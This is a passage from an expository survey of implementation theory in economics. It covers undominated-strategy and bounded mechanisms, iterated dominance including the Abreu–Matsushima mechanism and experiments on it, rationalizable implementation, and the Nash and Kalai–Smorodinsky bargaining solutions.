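Similarly, for agent 2, T₂ dominates T₁, T₃ dominates T₂, and so on, and every Tₖ dominates every V. Only S is undominated, because nothing else gives outcome a against Q. The agents therefore send P and S, and the outcome is b. In θ′, where agent 1 prefers b, P and Q switch roles. P₁ dominates P, each Pₖ₊₁ dominates Pₖ, and Q dominates every Qₖ. Agent 1 sends Q, and the outcome is a.

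This rule cannot be Nash implemented. In θ, the messages Q₁ and S lead to a, both agents' favourite, so they are a Nash equilibrium and the rule would have to pick a. The same argument showed that unanimity was necessary, but it fails when dominated strategies are ruled out, because Q₁ is dominated.

But I find it hard to believe that anyone would play this way. In θ, agent 1 rejects Q₁ because Q₂ is better, Q₂ because Q₃ is better, and so on, and ends up sending P. If agent 2 sends S, as she should, P gives b, while any of the Q messages would have given a, which agent 1 prefers, so P and S are not even a Nash equilibrium.

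### Bounded mechanisms

Jackson's remedy was to allow only *bounded* mechanisms, in which, in every state, each dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated one. Every finite mechanism is bounded, because an agent who keeps switching to a dominating strategy eventually reaches an undominated one. The mechanism above is not bounded, since in θ only other dominated messages dominate Q₁.

Jackson proved that any rule implemented in undominated strategies by a bounded mechanism is *strategy-resistant*. Suppose F picks a in some state, and then agent i's preferences change while everyone else's stay the same. The condition requires F to pick some outcome in the new state that agent i now likes at least as much as a.

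To prove this, suppose F picks a in the first state. Then some combination of undominated messages produces a. Now let agent i's preferences change. If her message is still undominated, the same messages still produce a, so F must pick a in the new state too. If it has become dominated, then by boundedness some undominated message dominates it. If she sends that message and the others keep theirs, she gets an outcome at least as good as a under her new preferences, and F must pick that outcome in the new state.

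For social choice functions, strategy-resistance is the same as strategy-proofness. An agent with the new preferences must get an outcome from reporting them truthfully that she likes at least as much as a, the outcome she would get by reporting the old ones. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies again, and the designer is left with only dictatorships wherever its assumptions hold.

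Strategy-resistance also implies a form of unanimity. Suppose preferences are strict, any combination of individual rankings is possible, and F picks a in some state. If one agent's ranking changes so that a is on top, F must pick something she likes at least as much as a, which can only be a. The same argument applies to each of the other agents in turn, so F still picks a when everyone ranks it first. As with Nash implementation, F can fail to pick an outcome that everyone ranks first only if it never picks that outcome in any state. The rule in Jackson's example is not strategy-resistant, because it picks a in θ′ but drops it when agent 1 comes to prefer it.

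Boundedness is much less restrictive when the designer also assumes equilibrium. Chung and Ely's mechanism has only four combinations of messages, so it is bounded, yet the function it implements is not strategy-proof. In θ′, the function picks c, but agent 2 prefers a, which it picks when she has her other ranking. Without the equilibrium assumption, the same mechanism could produce either a or b in θ and either a or c in θ′, because T and B are both undominated for agent 1. To choose correctly between them, agent 1 must predict agent 2's message, which requires knowing agent 2's preferences.

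*Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, 1994) gives conditions for this kind of implementation that hold in virtually all economic environments. According to Palfrey's survey, bounded mechanisms can implement every rule that is Nash implementable. If people can throw goods away, these mechanisms can implement any rule for dividing goods that always gives everyone some of each good.

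### Rules that allow several outcomes

When agents know only their own preferences, the designer can still gain something by accepting more than one outcome in a state. A simple example is the rule that accepts any agent's favourite outcome. Each agent announces a ranking and a number, and a modulo game with the numbers determines whose announced favourite becomes the outcome. Naming a false favourite is dominated by naming the true one with the same number. No number dominates another, so any agent's favourite can be the outcome.

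It is harder to include a *compromise*, a Pareto optimal outcome that is nobody's favourite. Sen describes the difficulty. To make lies dominated, the designer seems to need a strategy that gets each agent her true favourite, but that strategy may also dominate the one that leads to the compromise. Suppose agent 1 ranks the outcomes a, c, b and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, so that c is a compromise. For this one state, a small game avoids the difficulty:

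| | Agent 2 sends L | Agent 2 sends R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends T | b | a |
| Agent 1 sends B | c | b |

Agent 1 can get her favourite, a, only by sending T. But if agent 2 sends L, T gives b, and agent 1 prefers the compromise she gets from B. Agent 2 does better with L against one of agent 1's messages and with R against the other. All four messages are therefore undominated, so any of the three outcomes can occur. A real mechanism must do this in every state at once and never produce an outcome that is not Pareto optimal.

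Börgers showed in 1991 that a variant of approval voting does so when there are three outcomes, but fails when there are four or more. He also proved that, with two agents or three outcomes, no bounded mechanism can implement a Pareto optimal rule that, in some state, picks *only* compromises. *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* (Mukherjee, 2018) extended this result to any number of agents and outcomes, for rules that pick only compromises when the agents almost agree.

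For almost three decades, it was not known whether the full Pareto rule could be implemented with more outcomes. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019) proved that it can when preferences are strict. In their mechanism, agents have some strategies that aim for a favourite outcome and others that lead to compromises. As in the small game, there are always situations where the compromising strategy does strictly better. A designer can therefore allow compromises without knowing the agents' preferences, although she cannot force the agents to choose them.

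This can also help with payments. Suppose that in an auction the highest bidder values the object at 10 and the next at 5, so a second-price auction raises 5. Mukherjee, Muto and Sen (2024), in *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design, public good provision*, consider a rule that also allows the winner to pay her full value, 10. They prove that a finite mechanism can implement a rule of this kind when the possible values come from a finite list. Revenue would then be either 5 or 10, so the seller never earns less than in the second-price auction and may earn more. Similarly, the designer of a Groves-type mechanism for a public good can add an outcome in which the payments balance exactly.

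The extra outcomes give no one a reason to lie, because each agent's best outcome in the enlarged set is still the one from the original, strategy-proof mechanism. But the bidder who pays 10 does not benefit from the auction, and the theory gives the seller no reason to expect her to choose the strategies that lead to that payment, so the gain is uncertain. Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, argues that weak implementation is the more natural goal in this setting, since a designer who makes no prediction about which undominated strategies people play cannot count on any particular outcome.

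### Why there may be no simple test

Strategy-resistance is necessary but not sufficient for a bounded mechanism to implement a rule in undominated strategies. Sen cites Ohseto's 1994 result that the plurality rule is strategy-resistant in some cases where no bounded mechanism implements it in undominated strategies.

A simple exact condition would be easier to find if the designer could restrict attention to direct mechanisms. She can do this for dominant strategies by deleting the messages that nobody uses, but not for undominated strategies, where deleting unused messages can change what agents choose. In Jackson's example, agent 2 never sends any T or V, but their presence makes agent 1 choose P. If the designer deleted them, agent 1 would compare her messages only against S, and in θ she would get a by sending Q.

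Carroll proved that no other limit on the number of messages can replace the revelation principle. For every number M, there is a rule for two agents, each with two possible rankings, that a finite mechanism can implement, but only if it gives each agent at least M strategies. In his construction, the rule never accepts the same outcome for both of agent 1's rankings, so no strategy can be undominated for both. A strategy that is undominated for her first ranking must be dominated by another strategy for her second. That one must be dominated by another for her first ranking, and so on. In a finite mechanism this sequence eventually loops, and Carroll chose the rankings so that every loop is long.

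His theorem does not rule out simple answers for particular problems, such as auctions. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents* (Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers, 2017) gives an exact condition for agents who report their rankings several times and, other things being equal, prefer to lie fewer times. With two agents, the condition applies to every table whose rows follow an infinite sequence of rankings for agent 1 and whose columns follow one for agent 2. For each outcome a that F picks for the first pair of rankings, the designer must be able to fill in the table, starting with a, so that every cell contains an outcome F picks for the rankings of its row and column. Each step down must leave agent 1 at least as well off according to the new row's ranking, and each step across must leave agent 2 at least as well off according to the new column's ranking. The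 Pareto rule satisfies this condition, but the condition is not easy to check because it involves infinite sequences of rankings.

### Small doubts about preferences

Undominated Nash equilibrium has a different weakness, because its results can depend on agents being perfectly informed. In Chung and Ely's two-by-two example, L is dominated in θ′ because agent 2 knows that she prefers c to b. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a small chance that the state is θ, where she prefers b, while agent 1 knows the state. Agent 1 might send T in θ′ and B in θ. Against that strategy, L and R both give a in θ′, but in θ, L gives b and R gives c. L is then strictly better, so R no longer dominates it. T and L are now an undominated equilibrium, and the outcome in θ′ is a instead of the c that the designer wanted. This happens however small agent 2's doubt is, as long as it is not zero.

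Chung and Ely prove that every mechanism for a non-monotonic function has this problem, even one that uses infinite chains and integer games, at least when preferences are strict. They require all the undominated equilibria to have the right outcomes both under complete information and in the limit as small doubts vanish. With three or more agents, a function can meet this requirement if it satisfies slightly stronger versions of Maskin's conditions, monotonicity and no veto power, and there is some way to make each agent worse off.

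The argument requires agents to be unsure of their *own* preferences. If agent 2 knows that she prefers c to b and is unsure only about agent 1's preferences, R still dominates L. Chung and Ely prove this in general, and suggest that their objection matters less for problems such as exchanging ordinary goods, where people know what they like.

The objection seems strong, however, for some contracts. Suppose an employee and his employer can both observe his effort, which determines her future profits, but a court cannot, and the contract should reward high effort. By the time the payments are made, his effort is in the past, so his preferences over payments no longer depend on it. Hers do, because she is more willing to take risks when she expects high profits. A contract could use this change in her preferences to make some of her false reports dominated. But she may suspect that the employee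 knows slightly better than she does how hard he worked, and therefore how profitable the firm will be. The same problem arises between the home owner and the contractor if the contractor knows more about the quality of the pipes.

Fixed payments that vary with effort are also not monotonic. If the employer prefers a gamble to a fixed payment when she expects low profits, she also prefers it when she expects high ones. So no gamble moves up in her ranking relative to the fixed payment when she expects low profits instead of high ones, and a monotonic rule would have to pay the same in both cases. Chung and Ely conclude that a contract with the ideal payments works under complete information, but not if the employer has even slight doubts.

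### Whether people avoid dominated strategies

The experiments with strategy-proof mechanisms provide some evidence, because a dominant strategy weakly dominates every strategy that is not also dominant. Subjects made weakly dominated choices about half the time in the mechanisms where many lies earn as much as the truth, even with payoff tables in front of them. They did so less often in the secure mechanism and the rising-price auction.

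People seem to avoid dominated strategies when they would lose by playing them, or when the comparison is easy. But a designer most needs people to avoid them in a bad equilibrium, where by definition nobody loses by playing her part. The bidder who offers 20 for an object worth 5 to her gets it for nothing, so experience in that equilibrium would never teach her that the bid is a mistake. The subjects who got stuck at bad equilibria in the laboratory may have been in the same position.

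The three voters are probably a more favourable case, since it is easy to see that a vote for y can only help y. Dominated strategies would be much harder to find in a mechanism with hundreds of messages, which Carroll's theorem sometimes requires.

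## Ruling out dominated strategies repeatedly

In Chung and Ely's two-by-two mechanism, both of agent 1's messages are undominated, and the better one depends on what agent 2 sends. Agent 1 can predict his message without assuming equilibrium. If she knows agent 2's ranking and expects him to avoid dominated messages, she can rule out one of his messages. Only one of her own messages is then best, and in each state it leads to the outcome the designer wants.

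Each round of *iterated elimination of dominated strategies* removes the strategies that are dominated in the game that remains. A game is *dominance solvable* if only one outcome is left at the end. The agents need to know each other's preferences, as in Nash implementation, and each extra round requires them to trust each other's reasoning one step further.

### When the order of elimination matters

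One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it is better for the agent whatever the others do. In a finite game, the order of removing strictly dominated strategies does not affect which strategies survive. A strictly dominated strategy is still worse than the one that dominates it after some of the other agents' strategies are removed. If the dominating strategy is removed first, a third strategy must dominate it, and that one dominates the original too. Infinite games need more care, and *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (Chen, Long and Luo, 2005) gives a definition of the procedure under which the order never matters.

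Weak dominance is less reliable. Suppose agent 1 ranks the outcomes b, a, c, while agent 2 is indifferent between a and b and likes c least:

| | Agent 2 sends L | Agent 2 sends R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends T | a | c |
| Agent 1 sends M | a | b |
| Agent 1 sends B | c | b |

For agent 1, M weakly dominates both T and B. Eliminating T first makes L dominated for agent 2, because only L can still lead to c, and the outcome is b. Eliminating B first makes R dominated for the same reason, and the outcome is a. Eliminating T and B together leaves agent 2 with no reason to prefer either message, and both a and b remain possible. A designer who relies on weak dominance therefore has to check that every order of elimination gives the same outcome.

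### Voting by veto

Moulin (1979), in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*, proposed dominance solvability as a weaker substitute for strategy-proofness. One of his examples is voting by veto, in which voters take turns striking out an outcome until one is left. Suppose voter 1 ranks three outcomes a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a. Voter 1 strikes first, and voter 2 sees which outcome she struck out.

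Voter 2 has eight strategies, since he must plan a reply to each of three possible strikes and has two choices each time. One plan weakly dominates the other seven, namely to strike whichever remaining outcome he likes less. Once the others have gone, voter 1 can predict the result of each of her moves:

| Voter 1 strikes | What is left | Voter 2 strikes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b and c | b | c |
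| b | a and c | a | c |
| c | a and b | a | b |

She strikes c, he strikes a, and the outcome is the compromise b. It would also be b if voter 2 went first.

With any other strict rankings, voter 2's favourite wins unless voter 1 strikes it, in which case his second choice wins. Voter 1 therefore in effect chooses between voter 2's two best outcomes. The rule never gives either voter their worst outcome. It is also unanimous and neither voter is a dictator, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it cannot be strategy-proof. For example, if voter 1 ranks the outcomes b, c, a and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a, the rule picks b. In a direct mechanism, voter 2 could claim to rank them c, a, b. The choice would then be between c and a, and the rule would pick c, his favourite.

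In the veto game, voter 2 could try to get the same result by threatening to leave a if voter 1 strikes c. If she believed him, she would strike something else, and c would win. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so voting by veto does not implement the rule in Nash equilibrium. But voter 2 would hurt himself by carrying out the threat, so the first round of elimination removes his strategy. The game escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because voter 2 cannot commit himself to a lie.

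Other games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move work similarly. *Generalizing Gale’s theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* extends Gale's result that solving such a game backwards from its last move amounts to eliminating dominated strategies.

Plurality voting is only sometimes dominance solvable. Suppose seven people each vote for one of three candidates, a, b and c, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Five of the voters rank c last. Voting for one's last choice is weakly dominated, so c gets at most two votes, and a or b gets at least three. Since c cannot win, each voter then votes for whichever of a and b she prefers, and the majority's choice wins. *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?* (Dhillon and Lockwood, 1999) proves that a three-candidate game is dominance solvable if more than two thirds of the voters rank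 the same candidate last.

Basteck compares voting rules by the outcomes that remain when voters repeatedly rule out dominated strategies. Among rules for three candidates that award points by rank, only the Borda rule always elects a candidate whom everyone prefers and, when everyone agrees on the worst candidate, elects the majority's choice between the other two. The Borda rule can fail to elect the majority's choice when people vote sincerely, so it does better here with strategic voters than one might expect.

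### Settling for almost the right outcome

Voting by veto suits one particular rule, but a designer who accepts a small chance of the wrong outcome can implement nearly any social choice function by iterated elimination. Sen and Abreu (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, call a function *virtually implementable* if, for any margin of error, however small, some game has a unique equilibrium outcome within that margin of the right one in every state. The outcomes are lotteries, so a designer might aim for a 99% chance of the right result.

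This small concession makes monotonicity unnecessary, as King Solomon's dispute illustrates. Solomon could not implement his rule because Beth's ranking of the relevant outcomes gave her no useful reason to object when both women named Ann. Suppose that, if both name Ann, Ann gets the baby with probability 99% and Solomon cuts him in half with probability 1%. Beth may object, in which case Ann gets the baby for certain. If Beth is the impostor, she would rather have the baby cut in half than see Ann get him, so she does not object. If she is the mother, her ranking is reversed, so she objects and upsets the false agreement.

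The same trick works in general. Monotonicity is demanding because it requires a change in someone's preference between the chosen outcome and another outcome. When the designer can add a small chance of any outcome, a change anywhere in someone's preferences over lotteries is enough. If an expected-utility maximiser prefers lottery x to lottery y, she also prefers a 1% chance of x to a 1% chance of y when the other 99% is the same.

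A drawback in the example is that Solomon would have to be willing to cut a baby in half one time in a hundred, even after both women had told the truth. In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) object that the unlikely outcomes may be very inefficient or unfair, and that the approach achieves much less with only two agents.

### The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

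*Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) proves that, with three or more agents and very weak conditions on preferences, a designer can virtually implement any social choice function f by iterated elimination of *strictly* dominated strategies. The mechanism is finite, and the result still holds when agents use mixed strategies. The mechanism splits a large decision into so many pieces that a small fine outweighs what anyone could gain by lying about one piece.

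Suppose there are three agents, and none of them would pay more than $1,000 to change the group's decision. Each privately reports her own preferences. She also fills in a numbered list of 2,500 reports, each of which describes everybody's preferences. The designer uses these messages as follows:

- **Tests.** For each agent, there is a 1% chance that her report about herself alone determines the outcome. The designer chooses the possible outcomes so that a lie would cost that agent at least $100.
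- **Copies.** With the remaining probability of 97%, the designer picks one of the 2,500 numbers at random. If at least two agents reported the same state at that number, the outcome is the one that f assigns to that state. Otherwise it is some fixed outcome.
- **Fines.** The three reports that agents make about themselves together form a reference state. Whoever first departs from it in her list pays 50 cents, as does anyone who departs at the same number. Every departure also costs a hundredth of a cent.

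An agent who lies about herself loses at least $1 on average (1% of $100). By changing the reference state, she can avoid at most 75 cents in fines, including 25 cents for the 2,500 possible departures. So lying about oneself is strictly dominated, and everyone can conclude that the reference state is true.

Lying in the first report on the list is also strictly dominated. If another agent lies there too, an agent who tells the truth instead of lying avoids the 50-cent fine. Her switch to the truth may change the group's decision, but this report counts with a probability of only 97% divided by 2,500, so the change can cost her no more than 39 cents. If nobody else lies there, the other two agents outvote her, so her lie doesn't affect the decision and costs her a hundredth of a cent.

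Once everyone's first report is true, the same argument applies to the second, because anyone who lies there would be the first to lie. After 2,500 rounds of elimination, only honest lists remain. The outcome is then right with a probability of at least 97%, and nobody pays a fine.

A designer who wants more accuracy needs a longer list. To be right 99.9% of the time, she must cut the probability of each test to one in 3,000, so a lie about oneself costs only about 3 cents. The fines must be smaller than that, and the list must have at least about 30,000 reports.

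Abreu and Matsushima do not need money, since the designer can fine people by slightly changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The version with monetary fines is easier to follow, and Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, use fines in the same way. In their mechanism, agents report in turn and see all earlier reports, which is useful when the designer cannot keep reports secret. The agents report on themselves at the end, and the designer fines the last agent to disagree with the reference state instead of the first. Backward induction then leads everyone to tell the truth.

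The theorem holds even for functions that ignore unanimity. A designer could use this mechanism to give the three voters y with 97% probability when all of them prefer x. The proof that Nash implementation requires unanimity does not apply here, because the mechanism never quite produces anyone's best outcome. If the three voters all lied throughout their lists to get x, each could save 50 cents by starting to lie one place later than the others.

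With private information, the function must also be incentive compatible. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) recall that Abreu and Matsushima found a further necessary condition, measurability. Roughly, this means that the function must treat types alike if no mechanism could distinguish their preferences.

### Exact implementation with small fines

Making honesty strictly better than lying requires accepting the 3% chance of a test. A designer who wants exactly the right outcome cannot run a test after everyone has told the truth, so she can only threaten to run one after reports that honest agents never send. But an agent who expects no test loses nothing by lying about herself, so honesty can only weakly dominate a lie.

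*Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) shows how to implement any social choice function exactly by iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. It assumes three or more agents with complete information, and a designer who can use lotteries and arbitrarily small fines. The mechanism is finite. The order of elimination does not matter, which avoids the problem in the earlier example with T, M and B. Chen and colleagues later used the idea in their own finite mechanism.

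Moving from strict to weak dominance, however, gives up a guarantee of robustness. Kartik and colleagues point out that a small amount of uncertainty about the state creates no bad outcomes when a mechanism relies on iterated strict dominance. This need not hold under weak dominance. The designer therefore has to choose between a result that is almost right and robust to small doubts about the state, and one that is exactly right but guaranteed only when nobody has such doubts.

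### Do people follow the reasoning?

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that people would carry out so many rounds of elimination. They considered two players who each choose red or blue. Each gets a high payoff if both choose red, half as much if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. Without a mechanism, almost everybody would choose red. An Abreu–Matsushima mechanism can make blue the only choice that survives elimination, but Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players would choose red anyway. The three voters are in the same situation, since they would all be better off if they lied together.

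*A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) defends iterated dominance as an accepted principle of decision theory. Many paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality arise when a player sees an irrational move and must decide what to expect next. This never happens in Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, because everyone moves at once. They also suggest explaining the mechanism to its users, and urge experiments.

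In *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, Sefton and Yavaş (1996) ran the experiment with nearly the same game. Each player submitted a list of 4, 8 or 12 choices instead of a single choice. Each player earned 480 points if both chose red throughout the list and 240 if both chose blue throughout, with every choice counting equally. A player whose first red came before her opponent's, or at the same place, paid a fine of 90 points. A separate group of 30 students played each list length for 14 paid rounds against changing opponents.

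With 8 choices, each red is worth at most 60 points, which is less than the fine. A player should therefore avoid being the first to choose red, and elimination leaves only all-blue lists. The same is true with 12 choices. With 4, each red is worth 120 points, so elimination rules nothing out and all-blue lists are one equilibrium among many.

The results were almost the reverse. In the last seven rounds with 8 or 12 choices, only about one list in 30 was entirely blue. With 4 choices, 29 of the 30 lists were entirely blue in the last round, even though two players who chose only red would have earned 390 each after paying their fines, instead of 240. In all three groups, the typical list began with three or four blues and then stayed red. The subjects seem to have applied the reasoning only about four times, which was enough to fill a list of 4 with blue but not one of 8 or 12.

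One could reply that the designer was trying to make the players worse off, which is an unusual goal. Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment in which blue was better for both players but riskier, so that people tend to choose red without the mechanism. Neither side of the debate had doubted that the mechanism would work in this case. Over the 14 rounds, 43% of lists were entirely blue with 4 choices and 38% with 12. With 8 choices, 11 of the 30 lists were entirely blue in the first round, but none were by the last. Lengthening the list from 8 to 12 choices helped, as the theory suggests it should, but most subjects still did not do what it predicts.

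Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the simultaneous mechanism with Glazer and Perry's sequential one. Again the designer wanted the players to match on the option that paid less, 100 points each instead of 200. Lists had ten choices, and the fine was 50. About 87 students took part in each version, playing three practice rounds and then 14 paid ones.

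| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies that were not dominated | 95% | 98% |
| Games with the predicted outcome, first paid round | 0% | 7% |
| Games with the predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Games with the predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |

People nearly always avoided strategies that were dominated at the start, but they rarely completed the repeated elimination. Having them move in turn did not help, although Glazer and Perry had expected a sequential mechanism to be easier to understand.

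The subjects learned with practice. At first, three or four of the ten entries in their lists matched the designer's choices. In the last seven rounds, the average share that matched was about 75% in the simultaneous version and 58% in the sequential one. If the designer draws one entry at random, as in the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, this share matters more than the share of perfect lists, since a list that is mostly right usually gives the right result. But sessions differed widely: in the last seven rounds, more than half the games in one simultaneous session had the predicted outcome, and in two others none did.

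Neither experiment tested the suggestion that designers should explain their mechanisms. Sefton and Yavaş worried that subjects given an explanation would do what they thought the experimenter wanted. They also noted that an explanation helps only if each player believes that the others accept it, which seems much more likely when the mechanism is meant to benefit them all. On this evidence, a designer can count on about four rounds of elimination among newcomers, while the example with 2,500 reports would require several hundred times as many.

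### Rationalizable strategies

The solution concept in these mechanisms is closely related to rationalizability, which is defined without dominance. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to the other agents' rationalizable strategies. In a finite game, these are the strategies that survive iterated strict dominance when mixed strategies can dominate, provided that an agent may think the others' choices are correlated. Nash equilibrium also requires everyone's beliefs to be correct, which is hard to justify when people play a game only once.

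A mechanism rationalizably implements f if, in every state, all combinations of rationalizable strategies lead to the outcome f assigns. The outcome must be exact, and monotonicity is again necessary. Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, so if all rationalizable play leads to the right outcome, all Nash equilibria do too. A finite mechanism always has an equilibrium, at least in mixed strategies, so Maskin's argument applies to it.

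Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux began the study of this kind of implementation in 2011. Their main condition, *strict Maskin monotonicity*, differs from the ordinary one only in its preference reversal. The agent must strictly prefer the original outcome in the first state, whereas ordinary monotonicity allows her to be indifferent there. They showed that, with three or more agents, the condition is sufficient if f also assigns different outcomes to different states and never gives any agent her worst outcome.

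Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions* removes both requirements and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for single-valued rules, *strict event monotonicity*. The first requirement was very restrictive because it fails whenever there are more states than outcomes.

The second matters because the designer cannot influence someone who is already getting her worst outcome. If an agent's rationalizable message gives her the worst possible outcome, and no other message would give her a better one, then all her messages are equally bad for her. They are therefore all best replies and all rationalizable, so the outcome has to be right whichever she sends, and the designer cannot rely on her choice.

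Ignoring the agent who gets her worst outcome is easy if it is always the same agent. In one of Xiong's examples, however, f gives agent 4 her worst outcome in the first state, agent 3 his in the second and agent 2 hers in the third. The designer does not know the state, so she does not know whom to ignore and must rely on the other agents' reports. If agents 1, 2 and 3 all report the first state, she disregards agent 4 and implements f for that state. She handles the other two states in the same way. Xiong's condition also involves iterated deletion, and the order of deletion can matter. If no agent ever gets her worst outcome, the order is irrelevant and the condition reduces to strict Maskin monotonicity.

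### Two rounds with an honest agent

A slight preference for honesty can shorten the reasoning to two rounds and make monotonicity unnecessary. Suppose the home owner and the contractor both know whether the pipes are good, and the price should be 100 if they are and 60 if not. Each reports the quality. The contractor's report alone sets the price, and if the two reports differ, he pays a fine of 50 to a third party.

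The owner's report doesn't affect what she pays, so if she has even a slight preference for telling the truth, honesty is strictly dominant for her. Knowing this, the contractor expects to gain 40 by calling bad pipes good and to lose 50 in fines, so he tells the truth too. Without the preference for honesty, hardly any solution concept would help, because each party's preferences over payments are the same whether the pipes are good or bad, and the mechanism would create the same game in both states.

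Kartik and colleagues prove that two rounds of strict elimination are enough to implement any social choice function f with two or more agents if there is *separable punishment*. This condition requires, for each outcome f can pick, an alternative that the honest agent always finds equally good and another agent always finds worse. Large fines meet the condition. So does dividing goods, if f gives everyone something, because the designer can take away one person's share and leave the honest agent's alone. The result disproves a conjecture of Dutta and Sen, who doubted that such a condition would be enough for two agents.

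The two-round version demands much less of people than the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism. The owner needs to know only the quality of the pipes and her own taste for honesty, and the contractor needs to know only that the owner will not play a dominated strategy. It also has no unwanted mixed equilibria. In an earlier version of the paper, Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) describe a natural alternative that does. Three honest agents each name the state, the designer follows any two who agree, and everyone pays a large fine if all three differ. Honesty is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But suppose that in the true state, θ₁, all three are indifferent between the outcomes for θ₂ and θ₃. Then agent 3 may name θ₂ while the other two choose at random between θ₂ and θ₃, because anyone who switched to the truth would risk the fine.

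Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, had already shown that two rounds of removing dominated strategies are enough for agents with private information, without assuming honesty. Their mechanisms produce only approximately the right outcomes, but greater accuracy does not require longer messages.

How well the honest version works depends on how often the owner tells the truth. If she did so only 65% of the time, like the beginners who had to type out their lies in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, and otherwise reported the opposite, a fine of 50 would no longer deter the contractor from lying. Calling bad pipes good would gain him 40 and raise his chance of a fine from 35% to 65%, so the fine would have to exceed 133, and an honest contractor would pay it 35% of the time. At the 20% rate of truth-telling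 found with neutral labels, no fine would work, because lying would make the contractor more likely to agree with her. The owner would probably be more honest than the beginners, though, since she has nothing to gain by lying.

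## Bargaining solutions and the limits of simultaneous-move protocols

Most of the positive results so far need at least three agents, but many bargains have only two sides, such as a firm and a union, or the home owner and the contractor. Game theorists have several well-known ideas of a fair bargain, but no mechanism in which the two sides act simultaneously fully implements the best-known of these in Nash equilibrium.

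### Dividing a cake

Two agents share a cake and get nothing if they fail to agree. An outcome is a division of the cake, possibly with some left over, or a lottery over divisions. Each agent cares only about her own share and wants more of it, but their attitudes to risk may differ. They rank lotteries by expected utility, using utility functions u₁ and u₂ that assign 0 to getting nothing. A state is a pair (u₁, u₂), which the agents know and the designer does not.

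A *bargaining solution* picks one pair of utilities from all the pairs the agents could reach. The *Nash solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product u₁ × u₂. Nash showed that it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms, which Serrano (2004) lists in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*: rescaling an agent's utility does not change the underlying outcome, agents in symmetric positions get equal utility, the result is efficient, and removing options that the solution did not pick does not change its choice.

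In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the last axiom with one requiring that if new possibilities appear but the most one agent could get stays the same, the other agent does not lose. The resulting *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each agent the same fraction of the utility they would get from the whole cake, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

In this table, agent 1's utility equals her share, and agent 2's utility varies. The last case is an example of Serrano's.

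| Agent 2's utility from a share a | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| √a | 67% and 33% | 62% and 38% |
| a up to one half, then rising a fifth as fast | 50% and 50% | 62.5% and 37.5% |

The Nash solution depends on how the agents value shares close to the agreement, so agent 2's lack of interest in a very large share does not affect it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on how the agents value the agreement relative to the whole cake, so it gives her less.

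A designer can treat either solution as a social choice rule by letting F(θ) be the set of outcomes that give the agents the utilities the solution prescribes in state θ.

### The Nash program

In 1953, Nash suggested another way to support a bargaining solution, which was to model the negotiation as a game and show that self-interested players would reach that solution. Economists call this research agenda the *Nash program*. In Nash's own *demand game*, two players each name a share of a cake at the same time. If the cake is large enough to meet both demands, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every division of the whole cake is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who asked for more would end up with nothing. Both players demanding the whole cake is also an equilibrium, in which neither gets any.

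To narrow down the equilibria of the demand game, Nash made the players slightly unsure of the cake's size. Let P be the probability that the cake covers both demands, x₁ and x₂. Player i maximises uᵢ(xᵢ) × P, so she weighs the gain from a larger share against the greater risk of getting nothing. P depends only on the total demanded, so a small increase in either demand lowers it equally, and in equilibrium the ratio of utility to marginal utility must be the same for both players. If u₁(x₁) = x₁ and u₂(x₂) = √x₂, the ratios are x₁ and 2x₂, so player 1 demands twice as much as player 2. As the uncertainty vanishes, their demands approach 2/3 and 1/3 of the cake, the Nash solution.

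Some writers separate this program from implementation theory because only the latter has a planner. Serrano does not think the difference is substantial, since the agents can design a mechanism themselves and Nash also needed what he called "a sort of umpire" to enforce agreements. It matters more whether the rules of the game depend on the players' utilities. If they may, the modeller can ask the players to name the solution's payoffs and punish them if they do not. Because this works for every solution, it does not help explain any of them. The demand game avoids this problem because the players demand shares of cake, not utilities.

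If the rules cannot depend on utilities, some solutions are impossible to implement. Doubling u₂ does not change agent 2's preferences over lotteries, so it cannot change how she plays any game. But the egalitarian solution, which equalises utilities, would then give her less cake. No mechanism can therefore implement it unless the designer knows the units in which to measure utility.

### With two reports, nobody can tell who lied

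Maskin's mechanism relies on identifying a lone dissenter, which is impossible with only two agents. When their reports conflict, the designer therefore needs an outcome that rewards neither agent for lying. Such an outcome may not exist, as the case of two partially honest agents showed.

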